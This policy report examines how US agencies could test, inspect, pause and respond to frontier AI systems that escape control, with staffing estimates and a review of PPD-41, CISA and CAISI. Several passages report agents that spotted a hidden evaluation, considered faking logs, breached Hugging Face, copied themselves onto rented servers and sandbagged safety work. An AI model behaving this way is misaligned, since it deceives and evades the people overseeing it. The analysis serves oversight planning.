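Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it too little time or help. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. Results also vary between tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" hacking challenges and none of its "Elite" ones.

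An agency would also have to keep rebuilding its tests as models improved. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of the simulated networks that AISI then used, so AISI had to build harder ones.

Propensity is harder to measure, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. In April, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and took steps to hide who was running the test. The agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. Bad behavior is also hard to interpret, since a model may break a rule because it thinks no real person will be harmed. AISI could not tell to what extent Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish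 reliability.

An agency should test models both with and without safeguards and report the two results separately. Tests without safeguards may exaggerate the danger of misuse, because the public never uses the model that way. For loss of control, they are often more realistic. Many safeguards are separate filters that the developer runs around the model, and a copy of the weights on somebody else's server would run without them. OpenAI had also reduced safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

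Detecting rare behavior depends mostly on the number of test runs. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. After 100 clean runs, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. A developer running agents at OpenAI's scale could therefore encounter a problem in its first week that a careful tester had missed.

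In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They did not have high confidence that any of the studies' results would carry over to the real world. They called the evidence on self-replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed on it had conflicting results. They reviewed only models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they did not include Air and colleagues' later demonstration of a model copying itself between countries.

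Their overall grade for loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. They also argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous traits realistically. For example, nobody should release a self-copying agent onto the internet to test how far it spreads.

Tests are therefore much better at finding problems than at showing that a model is safe. They are still worth running, since the simulated attacks gave a specific warning about GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

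### Seeing inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant site. An AI agency could do the same at each major developer. Its inspectors would check what each group of agents has permission to do, which alarms have gone off and who decided to continue after them. With an inspector at OpenAI on June 27, the government would have known about the alarm, even if the inspector had agreed with the staff who let the test continue.

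Inspectors need a standard to inspect against. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and other agencies published voluntary guidance on containing models during tests and having outsiders test them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments. Congress could make a short version of it compulsory.

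Incident reports would cover what inspectors miss, and what triggers a report matters more than its form. If companies had to report only confirmed harm to outsiders, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until July 20. A rule that covered any agent reaching the internet or taking over a machine without permission would have produced a report in May or June. It would also produce many trivial reports, so the agency could ask for reports of serious cases within a day and a monthly count of the rest. It would check the reports by comparing a sample with the original logs and by protecting employees who say that something is missing. Uuk and colleagues caution that people may not detect the most severe incidents, or may not be able to recover from them.

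Requiring owners to register large data centers would also help, because officials would know where anyone could train or run frontier models at scale. Egan and colleagues estimate that the U.S. has about 74% of the world's computing power, nearly all of it privately owned. Registration would not help officials find an escaped copy of a model running on a few rented servers, especially abroad. To find one, the agency would need cloud companies to report suspicious rentals and other governments to help.

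An agency that did all this would hold the secrets of every major American developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies. It could reduce the risk by running tests on the developers' own machines and never keeping a copy of the weights. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. But Congress cannot judge an agency whose findings it never sees, so the agency should give the relevant committees its full results even when it publishes only a summary.

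### Ordering a pause and checking it

It is hard to verify that a company has fully complied with a stop order. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI overlooked one version of its prototype for four days, so an agency would need a list of every running version before an emergency, including the copies that engineers keep for experiments.

The agency should also be wary of the company's logs, since some of OpenAI's agents had looked into faking or deleting records. Better evidence would come from sources the agents could not reach, such as the data center's power meters and the network provider's traffic records. These can show that a cluster has gone idle, but not what an active one is running. It would therefore be much easier to verify that a company had shut down a whole cluster than that it had paused one model and kept training another.

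The law should account for the harm that mistakes can do. Congress could let the agency's head stop a single model or training run for a few days by giving written reasons, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A wrong order would then delay a developer by days instead of months. In June, Anthropic waited 18 days for the government to fully lift its restrictions, which had not required a judge's approval.

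### How large would the office be?

Nobody has run an office like this, so any estimate of its size depends heavily on the assumptions. The estimate below assumes six developers that each produce four frontier models a year, including some that the public never sees. That makes 24 models a year, the same rate as the six releases in three months that Frazier and Rozenshtein noted. It also assumes that each employee works 44 weeks a year.

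| Job | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | 24 models; 8 people for 6 weeks each | 26 |
| Build new tests | 6 a year; 6 people for 5 months each | 18 |
| Inspect companies | 2 residents at each developer, plus 6 at headquarters | 18 |
| Handle incident reports | 2 posts staffed day and night (10 people), plus 6 investigators | 16 |
| Track computing | A small team of engineers and analysts | 8 |
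| Secure the office and its test networks | A permanent engineering team | 16 |
| Legal work and stop orders | Lawyers and technical advisers | 12 |
| Management and support | 20% on top of the other 114 | 23 |
| Total | | 137 |

At $300,000 per person for pay, benefits and overheads, the staff would cost about $41 million a year. Model usage would add about $20 million, assuming each model needs 30,000 short behavior runs at $20 each and $250,000 of other tests. Secure facilities would add $15 million and outside specialists $10 million, bringing the total to about $87 million.

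That is close to AISI's present budget, although AISI has a wider research program and no inspectors. The total depends most on the price of a test run. If every behavior run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on Zero Energy, the yearly total would rise to about $193 million. If developers produced twice as many models and runs still cost $20, it would be about $116 million.

The NRC is far bigger, with about 2,800 staff and a budget somewhat above $900 million in recent years. The AI office would have about a twentieth of the staff and a tenth of the money. However, the NRC oversees more than 90 power reactors and thousands of other users of nuclear material, and it licenses plants before they operate. An AI office that had to approve every release would need considerably more people than this estimate allows. The NRC also recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates.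 The same arrangement would cost each of the six developers about $14 million a year, a small sum for companies of their size.

### Can the government hire these people?

Even with money for 137 posts, the office might not attract suitable applicants. AI companies offer some researchers millions of dollars a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. People who did join might leave after two years for a company they had inspected. If the office could not fill its technical posts, it would have broad powers but little of the expertise needed to use them, which could be worse than having no office.

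AISI's experience weakens this objection. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000, almost exactly the American ceiling. Yet The New York Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay for what some call a "tour of duty". The work is interesting, and some researchers think it important enough to take the pay cut. But people who come for a tour of duty eventually leave, and an inspectorate needs staff who remember what a company promised three years ago.

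Shares may be a bigger obstacle to hiring than salaries. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be valued at $900 billion. American conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher with company stock might have to give up far more than a salary.

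Special pay authority would help the agency recruit people and, even more, keep them. Congress has already let some regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, set their own pay scales. Paying 60 technical staff an extra $150,000 each would add $9 million a year, roughly a tenth of the estimated budget. The higher pay would not match the companies' offers, but it would make it easier for experienced inspectors to stay.

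Secondments, in which another employer lends staff for a year or two, bring in current skills quickly. A 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. Using staff from AI companies for inspections would also be risky, because they would expect to return to those companies. They would be more useful for building tests.

Licensed private auditors, which some bills in Congress would create, could pay market salaries and grow faster than an agency. But an auditor that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient, so the government would have to choose the auditors or check their work closely. Auditors would also replace only part of the office. The most obvious job to hand over is testing finished models, which takes 26 of the 137 posts, and some of those people would have to stay to check the auditors. The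 government could not sensibly hand over its power to issue stop orders or its emergency desk.

AI could also do some of the work. The outside researchers at OpenAI used AI agents to help them read transcripts, and AISI used models to simulate the internet. But an office that relied too heavily on AI might end up trusting models on the basis of other models' assessments. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a model that quietly underperformed on safety research, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed.

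## Who would respond to a runaway AI, and could Homeland Security lead?

No federal office does these six jobs today. If an agent copied itself to rented servers abroad tomorrow, as in the earlier scenario, officials would have to rely on plans written for hackers and natural disasters. Those plans suit AI better than criminal law does in one way, because they mostly apply whether or not a person intended the harm. But they work badly when a company asks for help with trouble its own software caused.

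### Which plans are still in force

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016 to settle which agency does what after a serious cyber incident. The directive names three lead agencies (White House, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, 2016). The FBI leads the "threat response", in which it investigates, identifies who is responsible and tries to disrupt them. Homeland Security leads the "asset response", helping victims repair their systems and warning other potential victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. An arson analogy published in Government Technology compares the asset responders to firefighters, which would make the FBI's agents the detectives.

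If an incident is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, among other things, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Joining gives an agency no new legal power, and each agency normally keeps command of its own people, so the group can coordinate a response but no member can overrule the others.

PPD-41 is apparently still in force. *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, Briefly's summary of Nextgov/FCW reporting, lists PPD-41 among the policies the administration planned to re-examine, but the White House does not appear to have published a replacement.

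The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which gives the details, also dates from 2016. In December 2024, CISA asked for comments on an update, as Bracken (2024) reported in *CISA pitches updated cyber incident response plan as an 'agile, actionable' framework*. The draft, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), covers companies, states and foreign partners as well as federal agencies. CISA does not appear to have issued a final version, so the 2016 plan presumably still applies.

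The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), another part of Homeland Security, publishes the National Response Framework for disasters in general. The 2019 edition appears to be the latest. If a cyber incident also does physical damage, PPD-41 directs the cyber group to work jointly with whoever is managing that damage under the Framework. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of preparedness policy, aimed at moving away from planning for all hazards at once. That shift could matter for AI, because the all-hazards approach lets the Framework cover an emergency that nobody listed in advance.

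*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the Chinese government's emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The U.S. directive on cyber incidents, PPD-41, does not mention AI.

### The scenario under current plans

The table follows the scenario from the rental charge onward and marks where nobody has a duty to act, or nobody has the power.

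| Step | Who would act | Duty to act? | Power to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the copy | The developer | None under federal law | Yes, on its own systems |
| Tell the government | The developer | None under federal law yet | Yes |
| Treat it as a national incident | White House committees, or any two participating agencies | No trigger for AI | Yes |
| Investigate | FBI | Yes, under PPD-41 | Limited unless it suspects a crime |
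| Help victims and warn others | CISA | Yes, under PPD-41 | Only if they accept help |
| Stop the developer from running the same agent | Nobody | None | No clear power |
| Shut down servers in the U.S. | Cloud companies, or the FBI with a court order | None | Cloud companies: yes. FBI: only with evidence of a crime |
| Shut down servers abroad | The host company or its government | None under U.S. law | The U.S. can mostly only ask |
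| Confirm that every copy is gone | Nobody | None | None |
| Deal with blackouts or other physical harm | FEMA and the states | Yes | Yes |

### Finding out and sounding the alarm

Nobody in government would notice that an AI had copied itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring seven warning signs, including deception and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. These signs would mostly appear in the developer's logs, which no federal official has a right to read.

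The company could then call the FBI or CISA, but it would not have to. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and communications, to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. ExecutiveGov reports that the administration delayed the rule implementing this requirement until May 2026. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reports that CISA was still finalizing the rule in September. The rule may well cover large AI developers as information technology companies. Even if it does, a company's lawyers could argue that an agent renting servers on the company's own account is not a reportable cyber incident.

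California already requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents," and Stix and colleagues point out that the law, Senate Bill 53, lists loss of control among them. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that quietly copied itself would qualify only on other grounds, for example if it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would report to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

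Suppose the company calls the FBI anyway. Under PPD-41, the FBI must quickly tell the other relevant agencies, and somebody has to decide how serious the event is. The directive's definition of a cyber incident includes an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information. The company's weights are on a stranger's server, so the event probably qualifies, and no one has to show that a person intended it.

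It is much harder to say whether the incident is *significant*. On the day the engineers find the charge, the copy has harmed nobody, and officials could reasonably disagree about what it is likely to do. The threshold for requesting a coordination group is fairly low, since any two participating agencies can do it, but no agency is required to.

It is also unclear who would be in command. PPD-41 gives national coordination to a committee chaired by the president's cybersecurity coordinator or "an equivalent successor", but the White House abolished the coordinator post in 2018. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, left in November 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Jay Clayton is running Cairncross's former office until the Senate decides on a successor (DiMolfetta (2026), *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton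 to lead White House cyber office*).

Clayton also runs national intelligence and chairs the SI Force, so he is the obvious person to take charge, and holding all three posts could save time. But the arrangement is temporary, and none of the posts gives him the authority to order an AI company to do anything.

### The company as victim and source

PPD-41 was a sensible plan for responding to hacks, where the company that calls for help is usually a victim. Federal responders therefore protect its sensitive information and generally let it decide how to notify the public and other affected companies.

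In the scenario, the developer is the victim of a leak, but its own agent leaked the weights. The developer may have reasons to delay a public warning, such as its share price or possible lawsuits. The foreign server company and anyone the copy might attack next would want the warning at once. Homeland Security can warn people who may be at risk, but under the directive it defers to the developer by default. The White House could fix this by ending that deference when the affected company's own software is the source of the threat.

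CISA would offer technical help, but the developer could refuse it. CISA can issue emergency orders to civilian federal agencies about their own networks, so it could tell the Census Bureau to block the copy's known addresses. It has no comparable power over a private company.

The FBI's position is only slightly better. It would ask the developer for logs, and a developer that had called for help would probably hand them over. If the developer stopped cooperating, agents would need a subpoena or a warrant, and a warrant requires probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime, though nobody in the scenario intended to commit one.

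### Shutting down the servers

If the copy had spread to American cloud companies, the quickest remedy would be for the FBI to phone them and ask them to close the accounts running it. They can close accounts that break their terms of service, and most of them probably would if asked. But they have no duty to search for copies, and an account running one looks like any other customer's as long as the bills are paid.

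To forcibly stop a runaway AI, the Justice Department would probably use its method against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In the 2011 Coreflood case, a court allowed the government to replace the criminals' command servers with its own, which sent the infected machines a command to stop running the malicious program. In an operation announced in January 2025, the FBI deleted the malicious program PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers. Since 2016, federal rules of criminal procedure have let a single judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts.

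This precedent shows that the government can lawfully intervene on thousands of private computers with a judge's approval, but it would help much less in the scenario. The 2016 rule applies to investigations of computer damage under the anti-hacking law, and a copy on rented servers has not damaged any computers. Central servers also controlled Coreflood's infected machines, whereas copies of a model might act independently, so the FBI would have to find them one at a time. The method would become much more useful once the copy began breaking into computers, but responders would want to start earlier.

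Foreign servers are harder still, because American warrants generally do not reach them. The FBI has staff in many embassies, and members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, maintain 24-hour contact points for urgent requests. These channels exist for criminal investigations. Formal requests for legal help can take months, but a cooperative server company could act within an hour. If the company refused, the president could try to use emergency economic powers to cut off its payments.

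He could also have the server hacked. In August 2026 the White House authorized government-directed cyber operations against transnational groups, with companies taking part, according to *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026). Critics warned about escalation and about blaming the wrong party. An escaped copy with no people behind it is not obviously a "group". Attacking a data center in a friendly country could also cause a diplomatic crisis over a server that its owner would have switched off on request.

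### Knowing when it is over

A coordination group dissolves when its members no longer need enhanced procedures or when one agency can handle what is left. That rule works for an ordinary breach because the victims can see whether their systems are running again. It is risky for a self-copying agent because quiet could mean either that the copies are gone or that some remain undetected. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how a contained system might leave dormant copies that restart once officials relax their controls. No agency has to keep searching or certify that the search is complete.

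FEMA would respond if the copy caused physical harm, for example by disrupting a power grid. Its duties are clearest in this case, but disaster law still fits awkwardly. Under the Stafford Act, the main law on federal disaster aid, the president can declare a "major disaster" after a natural catastrophe or after a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An AI-caused blackout would more likely count as an "emergency", a broader category that brings more limited aid. FEMA could then deliver generators and food, but this would not stop the agent that caused the blackout.

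### What the preparedness studies add

Researchers noticed many of these gaps before any agents had broken out. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the federal government would handle three AI emergencies. In its loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research until its staff can no longer follow the work, and the system eventually tries to take over. The paper recommends that, in the first 48 hours, the government halt further development of the system, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. Under current law, officials could count on being able to do only the last of these.

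Wasil and colleagues concede that their particular takeover scenario is quite unlikely, but their practical recommendations do not depend on it. These include a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers, an AI emergency unit, drills, and a clearer division of duties among agencies. In the scenario, worried employees could have alerted the government but did not know whom to call. A hotline would be cheap, and the government could set one up without a new law.

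A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments agree with developers on a definition and on criteria for detection, and consider mandatory reporting. It leaves much of the preparation for containment to developers, which is reasonable while the model is on the developer's machines but less so once it is on somebody else's. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices, so the two days that passed before the engineers found the rental charge may have made containment harder.

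The countermeasures that researchers discuss range from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks, data centers or power supplies. Gruetzemacher separates them by how officials would authorize them. For accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends increasingly severe steps, which would need approval at the national security level. He thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty.

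The distinction is useful, but responders might not know which kind of incident they were facing. Nobody told the agent in the scenario to escape, and nobody knows whether it would resist a shutdown. It would be safer to plan for resistance until there is evidence against it, at least for measures with few drawbacks. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. That seems optimistic for a hidden copy of the agent, since officials cannot contain something they have not found.

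Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe a case very close to the rental scenario, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They argue that even without knowing how likely this is, governments can work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers would stop it. They collected varied scenarios for four kinds of crisis and rated whether a government would need each of 13 capabilities and whether it could use them in time.

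Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 response capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. A gap mattered less in biological and cyber crises, because governments could draw on existing institutions. The researchers call these results illustrative, and the numbers deserve little weight. Still, the general point that one gap can defeat a response fits the federal plans well, because the FBI and CISA could both do their jobs perfectly without stopping the copy.

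They also rated mobilizing and coordinating institutions as helpful in most scenarios but decisive in only 4%, and containing a model's deployment as decisive in 32%. Homeland Security is much better equipped to coordinate institutions than to contain a model's deployment.

RAND runs exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. If the officials who hold those jobs did a similar exercise, they would quickly see which steps no one is assigned to.

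### The case for Homeland Security

Homeland Security has a good claim to lead the emergency response, because managing emergencies is already its job. By law, it serves as a focal point for natural and manmade crises, and FEMA's mission covers "all hazards". Neither provision depends on a product's intended use or a culprit's state of mind, requirements that keep many other laws from applying. The department also has regional offices, 24-hour operations centers and long experience working with state governments.

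CISA also ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about them in January 2025. The department plans a center for sharing intelligence on AI-related threats, according to ExecutiveGov.

Several outsiders want CISA to do more. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, gave a House subcommittee six recommendations for improving CISA's work with the owners of data centers and other infrastructure. These proposals would strengthen the department's contacts with the companies it would need in an emergency. But they mainly aim to protect AI companies and data centers from attackers, whereas a runaway agent would require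 protecting everyone else from an AI company's model. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) comes closer to addressing that problem by calling for clear accountability for protecting infrastructure from autonomous AI.

Congress has also given Homeland Security the closest thing to a statutory duty on the most extreme AI risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the department and FEMA to assess threats that could, over the next 30 years, seriously set back or end human civilization. These included accidental threats from emerging technologies, as well as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. The department had a year to report to Congress.

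RAND did the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after that deadline. It covered AI alongside five other hazards, found that AI could make several of the others worse, and discussed the possibility of people losing power to AI systems. The Act also required FEMA to update federal response plans with a strategy for protecting civilians, and then to test that strategy in an exercise. It is unclear whether FEMA has done either.

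The Act shows that Congress can add existential risk to an agency's statutory duties without much controversy. But it requires a new assessment only every ten years, with the next due in the mid-2030s, which is too infrequent to track models that improve every few months. The Act also gave the department no access to developers.

### A weakened department

Homeland Security's capacity has shrunk since 2024. In April 2024 it set up an AI Safety and Security Board of 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, which ended the board within a year. The board could only advise, so the department lost no legal power, but it did lose regular meetings with the people it would need to call first about a runaway AI.

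The same decision removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated major breaches and published reports on what went wrong. The board had no subpoena power, but it would have been a natural choice to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI chose its own outside investigators instead.

The staff losses are more serious. Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of CISA's workforce, have left since Trump returned to office (Greig (2026), *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The vacancy rate was about 40% in key mission areas, according to an internal memo described by the Daily Herald. CISA is now rebuilding, and in September it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, with priority for operational and regional teams (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

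These figures still leave CISA with about 2,000 employees, so it could absorb the 137-person office estimated earlier. Its bigger problem is a lack of expertise and standing. The hiring it describes would restore its former capabilities, which did not include finding out whether a model is deceiving its developer. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape AI policy, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the SI Force when Trump announced it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

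### Power over developers

Even a fully staffed CISA could not inspect an AI company or stop a test. Congress built the agency mostly around voluntary cooperation, and many cybersecurity specialists think this is why companies are willing to contact it. A developer might hesitate to report an escaped AI to an agency that could quickly halt its training run. This is a drawback of making the emergency responder a regulator too, although a legal duty to report, with penalties for failing to do so, would reduce it.

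Homeland Security has dealt with this tension before. After criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to close in May 2021, another part of the department, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. TSA could act within weeks because Congress had already allowed it to issue urgent security directives without the usual period for public comment. Because TSA gave the orders, CISA could remain mostly a helper. Congress could copy this arrangement for AI, and the House bill proposed in July would do part of this by letting Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous models. But TSA officials had overseen pipeline security for years, whereas almost nobody at Homeland Security knows how to judge whether a training run is dangerous.

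On the five tests, the department has the best existing claim to a role in emergencies, and its secretary is clearly answerable to Congress. Its legal duty to watch the risk is weak, consisting of a broad mission and an assessment every ten years. It has no right to inspect developers and no power to make them stop. Giving it those powers would mean building a technical regulator inside a department whose main strengths are disaster relief, border security and network defense. Congress could more easily put it in charge of the response once a model has escaped, and give the job of preventing escapes to people who know more about models.

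The president could improve the emergency response immediately. Since his administration already planned to revisit PPD-41, he could add a rule that any copy of a frontier model running outside its developer's control counts as a significant incident, however little damage it has done. He could also name the official in command, give CAISI a seat in the coordination group, and require the group to keep searching until it has accounted for every known copy. He would not need Congress because these are instructions to his own officials. Even with these changes, the developer could decline to alert the government, and the FBI would need evidence of a crime before it could force a cloud company to switch off the servers.

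## Could NIST's AI center take the job?

CAISI employs some of the few federal staff who could judge whether a training run is dangerous. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But CAISI is tiny, it has no permanent director, and Congress has never written it into law. Congress could fix all of that. It is less clear whether Congress could also give CAISI power over AI companies without losing the companies' cooperation, which lets CAISI staff see unreleased models.

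### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Its first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump took office in 2025. Other staff also left, and the institute had no part in that February's AI summit in Paris. In May, officials were planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without "safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He promised that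 companies would have somewhere to get a model checked and added, "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The center's duties stayed much the same, but its list of risks to test for no longer included system autonomy.

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) instead cites a Commerce official who said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary.

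The department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20, one day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head while continuing to run the rest of NIST. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

CAISI also lost some control over what it could tell the public. In May, the Commerce Department deleted the details of its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The agreements may still be in force.

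Officials ordered a pause on public reports in June, but it was narrower than some accounts suggest. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models that CAISI carried out after the order, one of them with the British institute, but no new report on an American model. Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, because open findings help other researchers (Budd 2026). The leading American models are the most capable, so the public is missing the reports that matter most for loss of control.

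After Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, still the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

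ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, reported on November 8 that CAISI officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who would not be named. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

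The optimists have a point, because CAISI had not benefited from its distance from the White House. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before Lutnick restricted them in June, yet Transformer found that their work had little influence on the decision. But an informal arrangement makes it hard for Congress to hold anyone responsible. If a worrying result never reached the public, lawmakers would not know whether Raman, Lutnick or a White House aide had held it back.

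### About 30 people

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. The Associated Press gives a newer figure of $10 million a year, which probably leaves out the loan.

CAISI had about 30 staff in mid-2026, less than a third as many as the British institute. The government does not appear to have published a newer number. The number may now be lower, since people have left and three senior officials may be working mainly for the White House.

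The office described earlier, with inspectors and an emergency desk, would need 137 people and about $87 million a year. CAISI has roughly a fifth of the staff and a sixth of the money. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for its tasks in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which do not include inspecting companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to put CAISI into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Some of the spending would overlap, because both sets of tasks could use the same test of an agent's hacking skill, but an office that did both would probably cost more than any of these estimates.

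The lack of money may already affect CAISI's work. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. This is weak evidence, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

### What NIST can and cannot do

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its job is to measure things accurately and help industry agree on technical standards. In a law enacted in January 2021, Congress added AI to this mission and told NIST to support voluntary standards and develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST can therefore study misaligned models, test them with a company's permission and publish advice, but nothing in that mission lets it require a company to hand over a model or stop a test.

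No statute mentions CAISI. Lutnick reorganized it by announcement, and a later secretary could abolish it the same way. Its current mission, as stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes the risks Lutnick listed in 2025 and does not mention loss of control.

In practice its staff have gone further than that. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for preparing for rogue AI agents, detecting them and recovering from the damage (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers harm from malfunctions and "unintended actions" as well as misuse. NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and to clarify how responsibility is divided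 among the companies that build and use AI. This is useful work on the right problem, but CAISI does it by choice and a new director could drop it.

Companies work with CAISI partly because it lacks legal power. A developer can show it an unreleased model and discuss what went wrong in training without worrying that the same officials will fine the company. Five major developers have signed agreements with CAISI, although no law required them to. Senator Budd calls its experts a "trusted resource" for AI companies, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

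That support is partly self-interested, since most companies would prefer a tester that cannot punish them. Testing and punishment are also less separate than they look, because Lutnick oversees CAISI and in June he took Anthropic's models off the market with an export-control letter. A cautious company lawyer would already assume that anything CAISI learns could reach him.

### Three proposals in Congress

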